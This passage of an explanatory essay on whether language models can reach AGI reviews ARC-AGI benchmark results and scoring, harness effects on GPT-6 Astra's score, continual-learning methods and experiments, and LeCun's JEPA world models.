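Size mattered much less than adaptation. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with 76,000 weights and no training before it receives the puzzle, which solved 20% of the first version's evaluation tasks. Another, with 7 million weights, reached 45%. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that large language models that answered without reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. (Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests.) The early failures were therefore good evidence against the strictest claim for scaling, that bigger models and bigger initial training runs would be enough, but poor evidence against language models in general, since the systems that later succeeded are also language models.

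The table combines these results with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and the foundation's other reports:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7% | | |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | | 3% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.5% |
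| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Some of the rise in scores on the two grid tests probably came from training on ARC puzzles or similar ones. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's colors, treating 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. A developer could go further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. Chollet called this "preemptive brute forcing" in a Fast Company interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence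 (AGI) News and Discussions*. Chollet and colleagues believe such overfitting helped, but can't tell how much or whether it was deliberate.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls (five keys, an undo key and a click), but isn't told what they do or what counts as winning. In one game, the player must discover that one key turns a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy the pattern in the top left corner. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter, and they contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

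Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, with 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. It built the private games to be harder than the public ones and to use mostly different rules.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes on its first encounter with a game. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, the level earns

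$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

(The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the 1.15 as well, but its text puts the limit for a level at 115%.) For a level with a baseline of ten actions:

| Actions taken | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The last row illustrates the formula but can't occur in an official run, because testers stop a model once it has used five times the baseline. Without squaring, a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed 100%.

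Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can write a million tokens of reasoning before it makes a move without lowering its score. The test therefore measures one part of Chollet's formula, the experience a system needs within the game. It doesn't measure computing power or prior knowledge, though the games are meant to make prior knowledge useless.

### The human baseline

At launch, the baseline for each level was the number of actions the second-best player used. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a change to the median player's count, because one person's lucky early choice could set an unreasonable standard. The median covers only people who finished the level, and with an even number of finishers, it is the higher of the two middle counts. The foundation's later comparison between people and GPT-6 Astra also used the median among finishers,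 so the reference point for both the scores and the comparison is a typical successful player, not the best player or the average person.

The average person would do worse. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. On the public games, people finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of twelve finished one of the hardest.

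momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that the launch comparison of 100% for humans with under 1% for AI was close to rigged, because the scoring defines the baseline player as 100% and punishes anything slower. The criticism of the 100% is fair, but it doesn't explain away the gap. Since testers stop a model at five times the baseline, a model that finished every level as slowly as the rules allow would score 4%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring, so it can have finished at most about a ninth of the levels, giving later levels their extra weight.

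ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that the models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In the bucket game, Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never connected the two facts. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the 1970s arcade game Breakout. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions using a wrong theory that happened to work, then got stuck on the second because it kept applying that theory.

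### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's adapter

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had tested the model with two harnesses on the same private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different settings of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI's adapter |
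|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The standard harness carries the model's reply at each turn over to the next, so the model can leave itself notes, but it discards the hidden reasoning behind the reply. The adapter keeps that reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long conversation. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares this to a person remembering what they had just tried. Keeping the reasoning also saved money, because the model didn't have to repeat earlier work. On games it solved with both setups, the model used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the adapter.

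TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness. When both models used that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That gain of about 55 points came from the model, so TNW's headline goes too far, though the adapter does account for the last 37 points.

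Those points can be credited to the model because the adapter adds no information about the games. Some earlier harnesses did. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one built by researchers at Duke University who had worked with a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that hand-built strategies don't carry over to unfamiliar games. OpenAI's adapter worked on nearly all of the 55 private games, as we would expect if it provides a general form of memory rather than strategies for particular games.

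The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, since no human player had to forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness, and now publishes both scores. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both accounts can be true if the features work only with OpenAI's models, in which case rivals need their own equivalents.

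Harnesses can also greatly improve the scores of older models. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent built on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games in August. Those games are easier than the private ones, and developers can study them, so the result is much weaker evidence than a score on the private games. But it suggests that some of GPT-5.6's apparent lack of intelligence was a lack of suitable memory and tools.

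The adapter matters less to the question about transformers than the headlines suggested. A success with it is still a success for a language model that can keep its chain of thought, because the adapter doesn't add the second reasoning system that advocates of hybrid designs have in mind. It is not a success for a single forward pass or for scaling in the strict sense.

### Fewer actions than people, at a higher price

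With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected AI to continue to need much more exploration than people, even when it succeeded. It now finds that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once the model works out the rules.

Replays show that Astra played by inventing a shorthand for each game and using it to record objects, coordinates and plans. For example, "retract10 to2" meant shortening a part of colour 10 to length 2. In a separate trial where it could run code, Astra wrote small programs to find routes through a maze and predict where the guards would move. That trial tested the model together with its tools, whereas human players had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

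The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. The foundation also estimates that the electricity equivalent of a player's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but this isn't a fair comparison with OpenAI's prices, which cover chips, buildings and profit as well as power. Astra was efficient in its use of actions, but it cost far more than a human player on either basis. Whether it learns "as efficiently as a human can", as one definition of AGI requires, therefore depends heavily on which resource is counted.

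In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. That score requires a system to finish every level, but not to match the human baseline on each. A system can score up to 115% on a level, so one that took 10% more actions than the baseline on the last of five levels could make up for it on the other four. By November, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%, so the result no longer depended on one company's model or adapter. Some other developers' models were still far behind, even when they did well on grids. Evidently, a model that can work out a rule from given examples can't always find one by exploring. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 and under 3% on ARC-AGI-3, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 84% and 72%.

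### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

OpenAI's president suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. The ARC Prize foundation disagrees. It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it gives two main reasons. The games have a narrow format, and they are closed and predictable. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal. Real-world work often has neither property. Each game also starts fresh, so the test doesn't measure whether a system keeps what it learns.

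Astra's success may also reflect preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* counts training on large numbers of generated look-alike games as overfitting, and outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has done this. The private games make such overfitting harder because their rules differ from those of the public games, but a developer could still train on games in general. If that is how Astra succeeded, the test measured something closer to a very broad skill than to efficient learning. People who have played video games all their lives have a similar but much smaller advantage.

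Critics can fairly complain that the standard keeps moving. Chollet's 2019 paper presented the first test as a way to compare the general intelligence of people and machines, and two more versions have followed. His answer, from December 2024, is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, which resembles the rule that Morris and colleagues proposed. Making a new test after each success fits that criterion, but the foundation is also considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems improving themselves, which fit it poorly because neither is easy for ordinary people. If the designers can no longer find simple tasks that defeat the best models, that would itself be evidence of AGI by Chollet's criterion.

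### Chollet's forecasts

When o3 broke through on the first version in December 2024, Chollet expected it to score below 30% on the second. It scored about 3%, so he was right that it would do poorly but overestimated its score. He has been less accurate about how long a test would last. He told Fast Company in 2026 that he expected developers to raise scores on ARC-AGI-3 as they had on ARC-AGI-2, but that it would be harder and more expensive. The first version lasted about five years, and the second took about 16 months to reach 90%. Scores on the third reached 99.9% less than six months after its launch.

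Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said in the same interview that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. After Astra's result, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). A poster in the forum thread had predicted that he would instead explain the result away as more brute forcing. In January he and his colleagues had still described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. Astra's games don't test for that kind of innovation, so the two statements are consistent, but the change of forecast carries some weight because Chollet designed the test to expose what language models lacked.

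## Learning that lasts beyond a conversation

Continual learning means picking up knowledge and skills during use and keeping them. A model can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without keeping anything from one game to the next, but an employee who forgot each day's work overnight would soon lose their job, even if they caught up quickly each morning. Many sceptics think language models lack this ability most clearly, because their weights normally stay fixed after training. Hendrycks's group gave GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories.

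### The case against fixed weights

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, regards large language models as a dead end. He explained why in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. An agent that learns from experience acts, finds out what happens and adjusts, so it has a standard for whether an action was good. A language model learns what people wrote, which in Sutton's view gives it neither a goal nor a way to check what is true. He also appeals to the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complicated than any agent that nobody can teach it everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what a particular client likes, which no training data contains.

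Patel objected to the point about goals, saying that models trained on olympiad problems do have one, and Sutton answered that mathematics is more like calculation than like learning about the physical world. The point is weaker now that developers also reward models for success at web browsing and office software, where actions have consequences. This doesn't weaken the big world hypothesis, because even a perfectly trained model won't know about a client who signed up yesterday. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about the company they founded, Javed accepts any amount of training before release and objects only that the learning then stops.

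Patel based his own version of the objection, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), on his experience using the models. He spent over 100 hours getting them to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them 5 out of 10. They improved during a session once he had rewritten a few of their paragraphs, but lost the improvement when the session ended, whereas his human editors kept getting better. Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

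The analogy is a bit unfair, since playing the saxophone is a physical skill and a lot of office work relies on written facts and rules. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he sees both as differences of degree that are shrinking. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI will learn white-collar jobs as easily as people do.

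In December 2025 he restated the objection as a dilemma, reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for exercises that teach models to use browsers and Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, the exercises are pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. But the exercises could be worthwhile even if models can learn on the job, because a developer trains a model once and runs many copies. Teaching Excel in advance may be cheaper than having each copy learn it.

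The argument from data efficiency compares how much language a model and a child need in order to learn. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 7 million a year, or roughly 100 million by the age of 14. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many as the child hears. This ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because a child also learns from sight and touch, starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and doesn't learn tax law or dozens of programming languages. But these factors seem unlikely to account for the whole gap.

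However, the comparison is about learning through changes to the weights. A model can often pick up a rule from a single example in its context, and in ARC-AGI-3 the best models needed fewer actions than people. Retaining what a model learns in context is the harder problem.

### Why new training damages old skills

The obvious way to make learning last is to keep training the model while people use it, but this can overwrite what the model learned earlier. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts that researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989.

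Suppose a network has only two weights. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. With weights (1, 1), it correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). We then train it on one new example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3. Only the first input is active, so training raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1. The network now gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4. Weights of (3, −1) would have got both right, but training didn't find them because the old example was no longer in the training data.

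Mixing old examples with new ones prevents this forgetting, but a language model has trillions of tokens of old examples. Other methods discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or freeze the network and train a small set of extra weights. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning speed, usually a very slow one, so that a new example changes only a few weights. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. Javed thinks this could work for language models, but only if developers train them from scratch with the new method, since the network has to learn the speeds too. The two hope to demonstrate it over the next couple of years.

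### From Monday to Friday

In the meantime, developers use substitutes. Suppose an assistant built on a language model drafts quotes for a small firm. On Monday it gives a client, Harlow, the usual 5% discount, and the manager corrects it, explaining that Harlow has been paying late and late payers don't get the discount. On Friday the assistant has to write quotes for Harlow, for a client who always pays on time, and for another who is two months behind. A person would give the discount only to the client who pays on time.

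The simplest substitute is a long context that holds the whole week's conversation. Attention can then draw on the manager's exact words, including the reason, so all three quotes could be correct. But at 200,000 tokens a day the context would reach a million tokens by Friday evening, and attention takes a great deal of computation at that length. When the context is full, the harness replaces older text with a summary. If the summary contains only "no discount for Harlow", the third client will get one by mistake. Patel says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an optimisation that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

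The assistant could instead write notes in a file that the harness loads every morning. This takes little compute, and the manager can read and correct the file. But the notes can become less accurate as the assistant keeps revising them. "Harlow pays late, so no discount" might become "check before giving discounts" on Tuesday and "avoid discounts" on Thursday, so the reliable client misses out on a discount on Friday.

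Retrieval stores Monday's exchange word for word. When a new request comes in, software finds the stored passages most like it and puts perhaps ten of them in the context. The quote for Harlow will very likely bring up Monday's exchange, because both contain the name. The request about the third client may mention neither Harlow nor late payment, so the search may miss Monday's exchange, and the model then can't apply the lesson from it. Searching more widely is also risky. In a 12-round series of code repairs, *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that how widely the software retrieved a skill could by itself determine whether the skill helped or harmed overall performance.

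Periodic retraining does change the weights. A developer collects examples from many users, trains on them in a large batch, and releases an updated model. As Javed understands it, the company Cursor does this with the model that completes programmers' code. The large batch protects old skills because no single example dominates it. But an update released on Sunday would be too late for Friday's quotes. Even a nightly update would pool the manager's correction with those from thousands of other firms, some of which do give late payers a discount. A separate model for each firm would avoid this conflict but would have very few examples to learn from.

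Google's Titans, which its researchers described at the turn of 2025, updates part of the network while it runs. Alongside attention, it has a small network that serves as a memory. For each token, the memory receives a key and tries to produce the matching value, and its weights change more when the error is larger. Surprising text therefore leaves a stronger trace. In simplified form, the update is

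$$M_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1}-\theta_t\,\nabla\lVert M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$$

where $M_t$ stands for the memory's weights after token $t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and value, $\theta_t$ sets the size of the change, and $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the old memory that fades. The manager's correction contradicts the assistant's own draft, so it may well leave a strong trace. But if 0.001% of the memory faded with each token, only about 0.03% of that trace would remain 800,000 tokens later. The network learns how much to let fade at each token, so it could keep the correction for longer. Somebody would also have to save each firm's memory between conversations.

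Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal from Google, extends the idea by treating a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Its test model, Hope, has some blocks that update often and others that rarely do. A correction that stayed useful could in principle pass from the fast parts to the slow ones, where later text would be less likely to erase it. Published tests of both designs have mostly used language modelling and retrieval from long texts, which are very different from a week of office work.

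### What agents retain in experiments

A good score on Friday doesn't prove that an agent learned from a correction on Monday, because it might have done just as well without the correction. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each system with and without its memory of earlier problems. It defines gain as the share of the possible improvement that memory delivers. If a system scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has improved by 15 of a possible 60 points, a gain of 25%.

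In one of the six domains, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing names, and the names change halfway through. The others include sales forecasting and poker. Some of the results, averaged over all six, were:

| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Everything in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
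| Retrieval (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notes and the playbook, but it tied with retrieval for GPT-5.4. Agents also tended to stick with early beliefs that feedback had shown to be wrong.

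Models usually did better with experience in *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Three models worked through 100 tasks in each of five fields, either in sequence with feedback or starting fresh every time. Working in sequence gave better results in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field. The gains varied widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex's score rising from 0.38 to 0.62 in healthcare but only from 0.73 to 0.74 in office tasks. Maintaining a library of written skills worked about as well as just keeping earlier tasks and feedback in context.

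Notes can even make a model perform worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles it could solve without any memory. The model wrote down lessons from them, with the correct solutions available, and updated its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of them. When it wrote its notes on all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the decline. Agents that managed their own memory usually improved and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps. Keeping raw records worked better than forcing the agent to turn them into lessons every round, which suggests that the firm should store what the manager actually said.

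The benefit may also be mostly speed. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents short series of related machine learning problems, with a 30-minute limit for most problems. One copy of each agent kept its session and files, while another started every problem fresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies with memory were ahead by an average of 24 points out of 100, mainly because they reached a working solution sooner. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points ahead of its fresh copy, but the other four agents finished within a point of theirs. In a separate test, notes from related problems didn't reliably lead to better results than notes from unrelated ones.

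Most of these comparisons are single runs. The problems also suit an agent without memory, because it can rediscover what it needs in half an hour of experimenting, whereas the assistant could not find out by experimenting that Harlow pays late.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests systems on 120 professional tasks of five levels each. Failing a level ends the task, and all later levels count as failures. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all levels and about 76% of the levels it reached (286 of 378). The experiment had no comparison with memory switched off, so the score doesn't separate what the model learned during the test from what it already knew.

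### Whether external memory is enough

All of these agents had fixed weights, and most benefited somewhat from experience. A defender of today's approach can argue that better notes and retrieval will be enough, and that people rely on diaries and filing cabinets too. The theorem of Qiao and colleagues supports this in principle, since an agent with fixed weights and unlimited memory could imitate a learner whose weights change, though training might not produce an agent that does this well.

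*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a sensible standard for the practical question. What an agent learns from experience has to survive delay and interference, remain open to revision, and carry over to new cases. The assistant would have to remember the rule on Friday, restore Harlow's discount if Harlow pays its debts on Thursday, and apply the rule to the third client. Full records meet the first requirement fairly well as long as they fit in the context. The evidence on the other two is much less encouraging, because Asawa and colleagues observed mistaken beliefs and relevant notes had only a weak effect in Qin's experiment. However, none of the experiments included GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, which both use their context much better in ARC-AGI-3 than earlier models did.

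External memory also gets harder to use as it grows. At 200,000 tokens a day, ten years in a job would produce about 500 million tokens. An agent would have to search or compress them, and either can lose details that matter. Most of those tokens would be worthless, and people forget most of their working days as well. But an experienced person's judgment doesn't depend on looking up the right record, and it is unclear whether notes can replace that kind of skill. Notes seem adequate for a discount policy but much less so for Patel's video editor, who has to develop a feel for what the audience likes.

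Whether a system with these additions is still on the same path depends on the addition. Notes and retrieval leave the transformer unchanged, so success with them would support the view that it is one part of AGI. Periodic retraining keeps the same network and repeats a process developers already use. Titans changes the design by adding a memory that carries information from token to token, much like the running summary that the transformer dropped in 2017. Sutton's proposal would change how networks learn but could leave attention in place, so he could be right that today's language models are a dead end even if their replacement is a transformer.

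## World models and other architectures

Sutton would change how networks learn, whereas LeCun would mainly change what they learn to predict. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. In Paris in July 2026, he said that large language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Other researchers would replace attention with a mechanism that needs less computation, or combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules.

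### How a JEPA works

Part of LeCun's case, as Dina reports it, is that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Video is plentiful, but most of what a camera records is unpredictable. Suppose a 10,000-pixel video shows a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day, and the ball takes up 100 pixels and the leaves 9,000. If the errors per pixel are about the same size, the leaves contribute 90 times as much as the ball to a network's total prediction error, even though no amount of training will let the network predict where each leaf goes next.

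In 2022, LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as an alternative. It predicts a list of numbers that represents the next image, and training can leave details that are hard to predict, such as leaves, out of that list. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) notes that such details are much less of a problem in text because language is already a compressed description.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a fairly simple JEPA that learns from recordings of images and actions:

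1. An encoder turns each image into a vector.
2. A predictor takes that vector and the action, and estimates the vector for the next image.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared distance between the estimate and the encoder's vector for the image that actually came next.

These steps alone have a useless solution. If the encoder gives every image the same vector, the predictor is always right and the vectors contain no information. Researchers call this collapse, and Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second term in the training objective:

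$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the estimate, $z_{t+1}$ is the actual vector, $Z$ is a batch of vectors and $\lambda$ is 0.1. SIGReg projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how much the distribution of values along each one differs from a bell curve. Identical vectors have no spread, so the penalty for them is large.

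To plan, the software encodes the present image and an image of the goal as vectors. Suppose the goal's vector is (3, 1), and the predictor estimates that plan A will end at (2, 1) and plan B at (3, 3). The squared distances from the goal are 1 and 4, so plan A is better. The software scores many random plans this way, generates new ones similar to the best, and repeats. It then carries out the first few actions of the best plan and plans again from a new image.

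The fresh image matters because each predicted vector feeds into the next prediction, so errors accumulate over a long plan. LeCun's objection to language models therefore applies to his own design too, and the remedy for both is to check predictions against the world often enough.

Predicting representations seems to help with long plans. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compared two models with the same predictor, one trained to predict representations and the other to predict the raw input. The representation model's advantage in reliability grew as plans got longer and images got noisier, and was largest at 25 steps.

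### Robots, mazes and boats

The best-known test on real robots used Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025. The model has 1.2 billion weights and learned from over a million hours of video, then from about 62 hours of robot data. In controlled laboratories, it completed 65% to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, according to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). Planning took about 16 seconds per action, against about 4 minutes for a comparable method that generates pixels, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). That is a big improvement but still slow for a robot arm.

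*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs to make longer plans. Each level predicts in steps twice as long as the level below. The top level makes a rough plan to reach the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the next level down. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. Planning with three levels also took less computation than with one. A version with the same three timescales but only one kind of representation had a little over half the success rate of the full three-level version, so both the shorter subproblems and the more abstract representations helped.

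The higher levels kept the robot's position and lost the details of its legs, which change too fast to predict far ahead. That was useful in the maze, but things that are hard to predict can still be important. For example, a driver has to take into account a child who might run into the road, even though the child's movements are hard to predict.

Zhang and colleagues had a version of this problem with videos of real robots in many different rooms. When trained only to predict, the encoder kept the background, which hardly changed within a video, and discarded the robot arm. Planning performance was zero. They fixed this by adding a term that trains the network to infer which action connects two successive states. They scored the resulting plans against recorded human demonstrations and have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

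How researchers collect the data also matters. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem by LeCun and two colleagues that gives conditions under which a JEPA recovers the true variables behind its images, such as positions and speeds. The variables must follow bell curves, and the data must cover the possibilities evenly. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the model recovered the joint angles with an $R^2$ of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) when the data was evenly spread, but $R^2$ never rose above 0.5 when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal. This is a problem for a system meant to learn while it works, because a working robot spends most of its time pursuing goals.

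*Counterfactual World Models* (Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku, 2026) asks what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. A boat heads north, and its model predicts that it will end up 10 metres north. A hidden current also pushes it 3 metres east. To estimate where the boat would have ended up on a westward heading, the method adds the difference between the model's two predictions to the actual outcome:

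$$\hat z(a')=z_{t+1}+\mu(z_t,a')-\mu(z_t,a_t)$$

where $\mu$ is the model's prediction, $a_t$ is the actual action and $a'$ is the alternative. In metres east and north, this gives (3, 10) + (−10, 0) − (0, 10) = (−7, 0), or 7 metres west. On four simulators, the correction raised $R^2$ from 38–46% to 86–96% without any retraining.

Balestriero and colleagues also proved that no model can answer such questions using only records of what happened. In a second, hypothetical river, any current that pushes a northbound boat east would have pushed a westbound boat west. If eastward and westward pushes are equally common, the records from the two rivers look identical, but the right answers differ. The method works because it assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. It can fail when objects collide or when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of each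 command. The theorem applies to a JEPA as much as to any other model trained only on such records, so it isn't evidence against language models in particular.

### What AMI Labs has produced

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product or research results of its own at the time. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and shouldn't be expected to release a product within three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

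AMI now has research to show, since all five researchers behind H-JEPA list the company as an affiliation. In September its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI has partners, including the healthcare company Nabla, but has announced no product.

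Some rivals have released more. In November, World Labs opened its Atlas model, which generates three-dimensional scenes, to developers (World Labs' *Research & Insights*). In the same month, a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which predicts an internal representation, as a JEPA does, but then turns it back into video. Its developers say this lets people compare the predictions with what really happens (WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events*, 2026). People can also check a JEPA's prediction against an encoding of the actual next image, but this won't reveal errors in anything the encoder ignores.

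The same weakness affects LeCun's claim about safety. In an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he says such systems are controllable because people give them goals and "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals." But the goal is a point in a learned representation. If the representation leaves out a glass on the table, a plan that knocks the glass over can score as well as one that doesn't.

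### Which parts are new

LeCun's alternative to language models is built largely from transformers. In LeWorldModel, the encoder is a transformer with 12 layers and the predictor is another with 6. H-JEPA also uses transformers as predictors. If JEPAs led to AGI, LeCun would have been right about language models, and transformers would still have been part of the path. Other proposals change different things:

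| Design | Network | What training makes it predict | How it produces a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language model | Transformer | The next token | One token at a time |
| JEPA | Usually transformers | A representation of what comes next | Searches for actions that lead to a goal |
| Text diffusion | Usually a transformer | Missing tokens anywhere in a text | Fills in many tokens at once |
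| State-space model | Layers with a running summary | The next token | One token at a time |
| Hybrid | Mostly running summaries, with some attention | The next token | One token at a time |

State-space models, of which Mamba (2023) is the best known, bring back the running summary that transformers dropped. In simplified form, each layer updates its summary $h$ with the new token $x_t$ by

$$h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+b_t x_t$$

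Here $a_t$ sets how much of the old summary remains, and $b_t$ sets how much of the new token is added. Mamba computes both from the current token, so it can adjust how quickly the summary fades, as Titans does with its memory. This lets it keep an important name through a long stretch of filler. Unlike most older recurrent networks, Mamba can also process a whole text in parallel during training.

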